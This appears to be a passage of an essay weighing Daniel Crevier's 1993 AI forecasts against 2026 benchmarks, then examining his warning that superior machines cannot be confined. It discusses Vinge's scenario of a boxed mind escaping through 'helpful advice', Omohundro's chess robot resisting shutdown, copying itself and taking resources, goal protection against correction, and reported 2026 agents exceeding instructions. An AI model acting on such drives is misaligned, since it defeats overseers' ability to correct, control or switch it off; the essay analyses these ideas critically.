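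In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc, whose axioms people wrote and checked one at a time, as the opposite of language models, which are trained quickly and automatically. They hoped to combine the two. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) grants that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but notes that this knowledge is mostly implicit. It is therefore hard to guarantee when a model will use it, a drawback that Cyc avoided.

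By 2026 the best models had passed the weak test or come so close that the difference hardly matters. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording, designed to be easier for people than for machines. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%, a gap that means very little with so few people. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outscore every model they tested.

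Other tests from the same year show bigger gaps. In March, *BrainBench* (2026) reported scores of 74–80% for Claude models and 70–74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. Questions that depend on an unstated physical fact were among the hardest, and the average across all models on the two hardest categories was only 40%. That average understates what the best systems can do now, because it includes GPT-4o, a much older model that scored about 40% on the whole test, and because newer models have since replaced the GPT-5.4 family. Letting the models reason for longer raised their scores by only about three points and lowered them on some kinds of question.

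Everyday reasoning can also differ from textbook logic. A boy who is offered five dollars to mow a neighbour's lawn assumes he won't be paid if he doesn't mow it, though the offer doesn't logically imply this. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step were nearly perfect when everyday reasoning matched formal logic, but followed everyday reasoning much less well when the two differed. Training on mathematics may therefore do little for this part of common sense.

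The best evidence on reliability comes from Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 simple questions in November. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of single questions correctly, but on average they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of groups. The top model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

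Occasional random slips would produce most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, since four independent tries with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also not a fair sample of daily life, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those on which a failure would be surprising. The concentration of failures in questions about pictures matters more. These questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped with them much less than with text.

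In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the AI company Elorian gives examples of these visual mistakes. It showed pictures to GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On all three attempts, each model answered that two more books would not fit on a library shelf that had gaps for them. Each also answered that the taut chains pulling a plough were slack, and took the crew preparing an aircraft to be visitors. Elorian picked these examples because the models failed, so they do not show how often such mistakes happen. But they involve the kind of physical and social judgement that the strong test requires. Machines in late 2026 come close to passing that test when someone describes the situation in words, but they do not pass it when they have to look at it.

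The common-sense forecast had therefore not come true by 2020. The weak version came true a few years later, and the strong version has still not fully come true in 2026.

### How close machines are to human equivalence

The deadline for Crevier's forecast of human-equivalent machines has not passed. He seems to have expected them within decades of machines with common sense, so the deadline is the 2040s at the earliest. Whether such machines already exist depends on what "equivalent" means.

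If human equivalence means matching the best people at some very hard kinds of thinking, machines have reached it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the work, but by his own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

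A more practical definition is a machine that can do a day of skilled work without help. This is now common in software, where AI agents often finish tasks that would take a good programmer a day or more, but it is not yet true of most other jobs. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested popular models on work from more than 50 industries, and the models scored below 25%. That was in July, and models released since then would probably do better, but a score below 25% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

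Machines also fall short of human equivalence in the full sense, which covers all mental work. Besides the gaps between industries, their small errors add up. If a job takes twenty simple visual judgements and a machine gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, but usually not on judgements as simple as whether a shelf has room for another book.

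Simon's old standard, "any work that a man can do", is even further off because it includes physical work. By 1988, as Mitchell recounts, Moravec had written that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Household robots still bear this out. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it could not yet do alone. No robot's record of running an unfamiliar household unaided compares with AI's record in mathematics or software.

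## The warning that superior machines cannot be kept at bay

Wired's October 1994 review of the book quoted Crevier as writing that machines superior to people "will be impossible to keep at bay". Other reviewers only hint at this claim. From this short quotation, Crevier may have meant that nobody could confine such a machine once it existed, or that nobody could stop people from building such machines and handing them more and more of human affairs. Neither reading implies that the machines would be hostile.

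### Three possible futures

According to Perry, the last chapter of the book considers three main outcomes. In the "colossus" scenario, advanced machines take over the planet and either eliminate people or keep them as complete dependents, like laboratory animals. In the milder "big brother" scenario, people survive, but the machines invade their privacy and restrict how they can live. In the "blissful" scenario, the benefits outweigh the harm, and people may become immortal and godlike through brain implants or uploading (copying a mind into a computer). Perry also mentions a fourth possibility, that AI never delivers what its supporters promised.

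The first name probably comes from *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones. Muehlhauser (2012) includes it in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk because it describes an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union to build superintelligent computers. In the film version, according to *Evil AI @ The Movies*, an American scientist builds a computer to protect the country from nuclear attack. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and enslaves everyone, which prevents nuclear war. Colossus is carrying out the job its builders gave it and doesn't need to hate people to do this.

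The big brother scenario could happen even if Crevier's warning is wrong, because a government or an employer could watch people with quite limited machines that never escape human control. The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes a similar point about other dangers in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He writes that a narrow program told to maximise investment returns, whatever the consequences, might start a war to profit from the shares it had bet on.

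Crevier's leaning towards the blissful future is consistent with his warning. Small children cannot restrain their parents, but most do well because their parents care about them. Similarly, someone who expects people to lose control of machines can still hope for a good outcome if the machines are kind.

Crevier also found hope in the possibility that people might become the superior machines themselves. Two researchers he had talked to held this view. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky expected people eventually to replace their brains entirely, using nanotechnology, which builds devices at the scale of molecules. Moravec wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that once robots could reason like people, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. If people upload their minds, they are no longer clearly distinct from the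 machines they would need protection from.

Crevier also thought uploading was compatible with religion. The historian David Noble quotes him in *The Religion of Technology*, and The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* discusses the passage. Crevier wrote that belief in survival after death was "not incompatible with the idea that the mind emerges from physical phenomena", then explained that a machine could support a mind. Noble saw this as part of an old religious hope expressed in technical terms, and he accused technologists in general of disregarding the harm their work could do. That accusation fits Crevier badly, since two of his three main scenarios are bad ones.

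### Why confinement might fail

No reviewer sets out Crevier's reasoning in full, but the warning depends on roughly three steps: machines will become more intelligent than people, a less intelligent party cannot contain a more intelligent one for long, and what happens to people will then depend on what the machines are trying to achieve.

I. J. Good had made much of this argument in 1965. He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would need the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it, so their safety would depend on its goals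 from the start.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He presented the paper at a NASA symposium at the end of March 1993, and Crevier's book came out in April, so neither man is likely to have taken the argument from the other's text. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Like Crevier, he based his forecast largely on the growth of computing power.

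Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. Drexler thought people could confine them, physically or by rules, and then examine and safely use their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which a person is locked in a house with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. At that ratio, ten years of thought for the prisoner take about five minutes for the captors.

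The thought experiment identifies a real weakness in confinement. A machine whose output nobody reads is safe but useless, and once people act on its advice, it gains some influence over the outside world. But thinking quickly is not enough to escape. A prisoner with no tools or information may be no closer to freedom after a thousand years, and a locked door can hold him without being intelligent. The builders also act first, since they decide what the machine is connected to and what it learns about them.

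Vinge himself saw that speed was a poor model of superior intelligence. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This strengthens the case against confinement, because people who can't understand such a mind can't list the ways it might get out. It also makes the case harder to assess, because they can't show that a way exists.

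Drexler's proposal works best where a simple procedure can check the result. For example, when the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a computer verified each step, so nobody had to trust the AI that helped to find it. Most valuable advice cannot be checked this way. No program can certify that a business plan or a new law will have only the effects its author describes, and people would be tempted to use a superior machine for such questions.

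Vinge thought rules built into the machine would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He likewise argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". This part of the argument depends on human rivalry, so people could in principle prove it wrong by reaching an agreement and keeping it. It also supports the broader reading of Crevier's phrase, that nobody can stop such machines from being built.

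Even without competition, a machine could follow its rules faithfully and still do something its makers would have forbidden. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow harm through inaction. Koch asks whether a superintelligent machine bound by this law should close polluting industries if doing so would cause a ten-year worldwide depression. The law doesn't settle the question, because either choice harms somebody.

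### Whether a machine would have a motive

Being able to escape does not give a machine a reason to do so. Wired's reviewer praised the book but wrote that one could "almost ignore" the warning, and asked whether machines could be taught to be petty and greedy. The question implies that struggles for power come from human vices, which a machine would lack unless somebody put them there. Shermer (2017), a critic of AI alarm, cites a later version of this reply from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

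The reply is right that intelligence does not bring human emotions with it. People, unlike designed machines, evolved in competition with one another. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the Whole Earth Review version of his paper, granted that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". But a machine may come into conflict with people even if it has no vices.

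Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, explained why in a talk in Memphis in March 2008. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so by its own standard almost any future in which it keeps running is better. Suppose it can expect to win another 1,000 games if it stays on, and there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off today. Preventing this is worth 100 games to it on average. If it can resist and would lose fewer than 100 games by trying, it will resist, without any fear of death or dislike of its owner.

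The same reasoning predicts behavior very like greed. A machine can pursue almost any goal better with more energy, matter and computing power, and it has no built-in reason to care who else needs them. Omohundro concluded that an advanced chess robot would try to copy itself onto other computers and steal resources. He also expected barriers to fail against a sufficiently intelligent machine, because it would treat them as more problems to solve. His argument therefore answers half of the Wired reviewer's question, since it explains why a machine could be greedy without being taught, but gives no reason for it to be petty.

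Omohundro's conclusion has limits. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, he describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument also assumes a machine that plans ahead and has goals concerning the outside world. An ordinary chess program only chooses the next move in the current game. It has no representation of its own power switch, so it won't try to protect the switch, however well it plays.

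The mathematics also allows for a tamer machine. Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics which says that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could drive in circles for ever and gain nothing. But the theorem does not specify what the agent must value. A machine could consistently rank being switched off at its owner's request above winning any number of games. The difficulty is to build a machine that reliably has that preference, and to know that it does.

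Omohundro argued that machines would also have a drive to protect their goals from change, because a machine whose goal changed would stop pursuing its current one. This drive is dangerous if the builders get the goal wrong, since the machine would resist correction, but it could help if they get it right, since the machine would have the same reason to keep a good goal. Much therefore depends on the goals that the first superior machines start with. Vinge reached roughly the same conclusion. He compared people to someone who sets off an avalanche and can still choose where to give the first push, though he admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

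A more practical objection is that people would turn a dangerous computer off. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and do that. Google's AI company DeepMind had already worked on an off switch, nicknamed the "big red button". This is a good answer for machines that people understand and can physically reach. Whether people could turn off a machine more intelligent than they are is the point in dispute, because such a machine might behave well until the switch no longer mattered. The button is dependable only if the machine's goals give it no reason to stop anyone pressing it.

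Shermer also quotes an argument that the danger is improbable because it requires five things in a row. People must build a machine equal to themselves, it must come to understand how it works, it must make itself superintelligent, it must begin to consume resources, and people must fail to switch it off. Long chains of conditions do deserve suspicion, since five independent steps with a 50% chance each would have a combined probability of about 3%, though at 90% each it would be 59%. But Crevier's warning is about machines that are already superior, so it assumes the first three steps. Only the last two bear on whether he was right, and Omohundro's argument links them, because a machine with a reason to gather resources also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

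Omohundro's argument shows that the Wired reviewer dismissed the warning too easily. It does not show that superior machines would resist people, because that depends on how people build them. The warning is much stronger as a claim about what people could prevent if the machines' goals turned out badly than as a prediction that those goals will turn out badly.

### How reviewers received it

Reviewers paid the warning little attention. Wired's review did not mention the year 2020, and Publishers Weekly gave the year but left out the claim that nobody could contain superior machines, so each covered only half of the forecast. Publishers Weekly also compared the book to a sermon preached to believers and predicted that it would appeal mostly to followers of AI.

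In a short review for libraries, reproduced on Fishpond, Hilary Burton took the prospect more seriously and repeated Crevier's question about the next intelligent species. But she objected to "tumultuous" in his title because she thought AI had promised so much and delivered so little that its history was more disappointing than turbulent. She recommended the book to computer and technology collections for its account of AI's history and for Crevier's knowledge of the people and the technology.

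This was a natural way to read the book in 1993 and 1994. The expert-systems boom had just collapsed, and a warning about machines too clever to control must have seemed remote when existing ones could not tell a patient from a bicycle. The warning was also a small part of a long history book. But the reviewers' reasons for setting it aside concerned how far off such machines were, or whether they would have human vices. None of the four reviews offers a way to contain a machine that is more intelligent than its makers and has goals that conflict with theirs.

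### The warning in 2026

Nobody can yet test the warning, because no machine as of 2026 is generally superior to people. Vinge's forecast period for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports agents that exceeded their instructions, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) counts 19 such cases published by OpenAI. These cases show that a machine can overstep its limits without being superior to people or having been taught to be greedy, but they do not show that people cannot contain it. Anthropic, for example, responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Companies can still restrict their machines in this way, but Crevier claims that one day they will not be able to.

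Even building a superior machine might not show whether Crevier's warning was correct. If the machine escaped a serious attempt to confine it, he would be right about that attempt at least. If it stayed confined, the barrier might have worked, or the machine might have had no wish to leave. Only a working barrier would count against him, and outside observers might be unable to tell the two cases apart for years.
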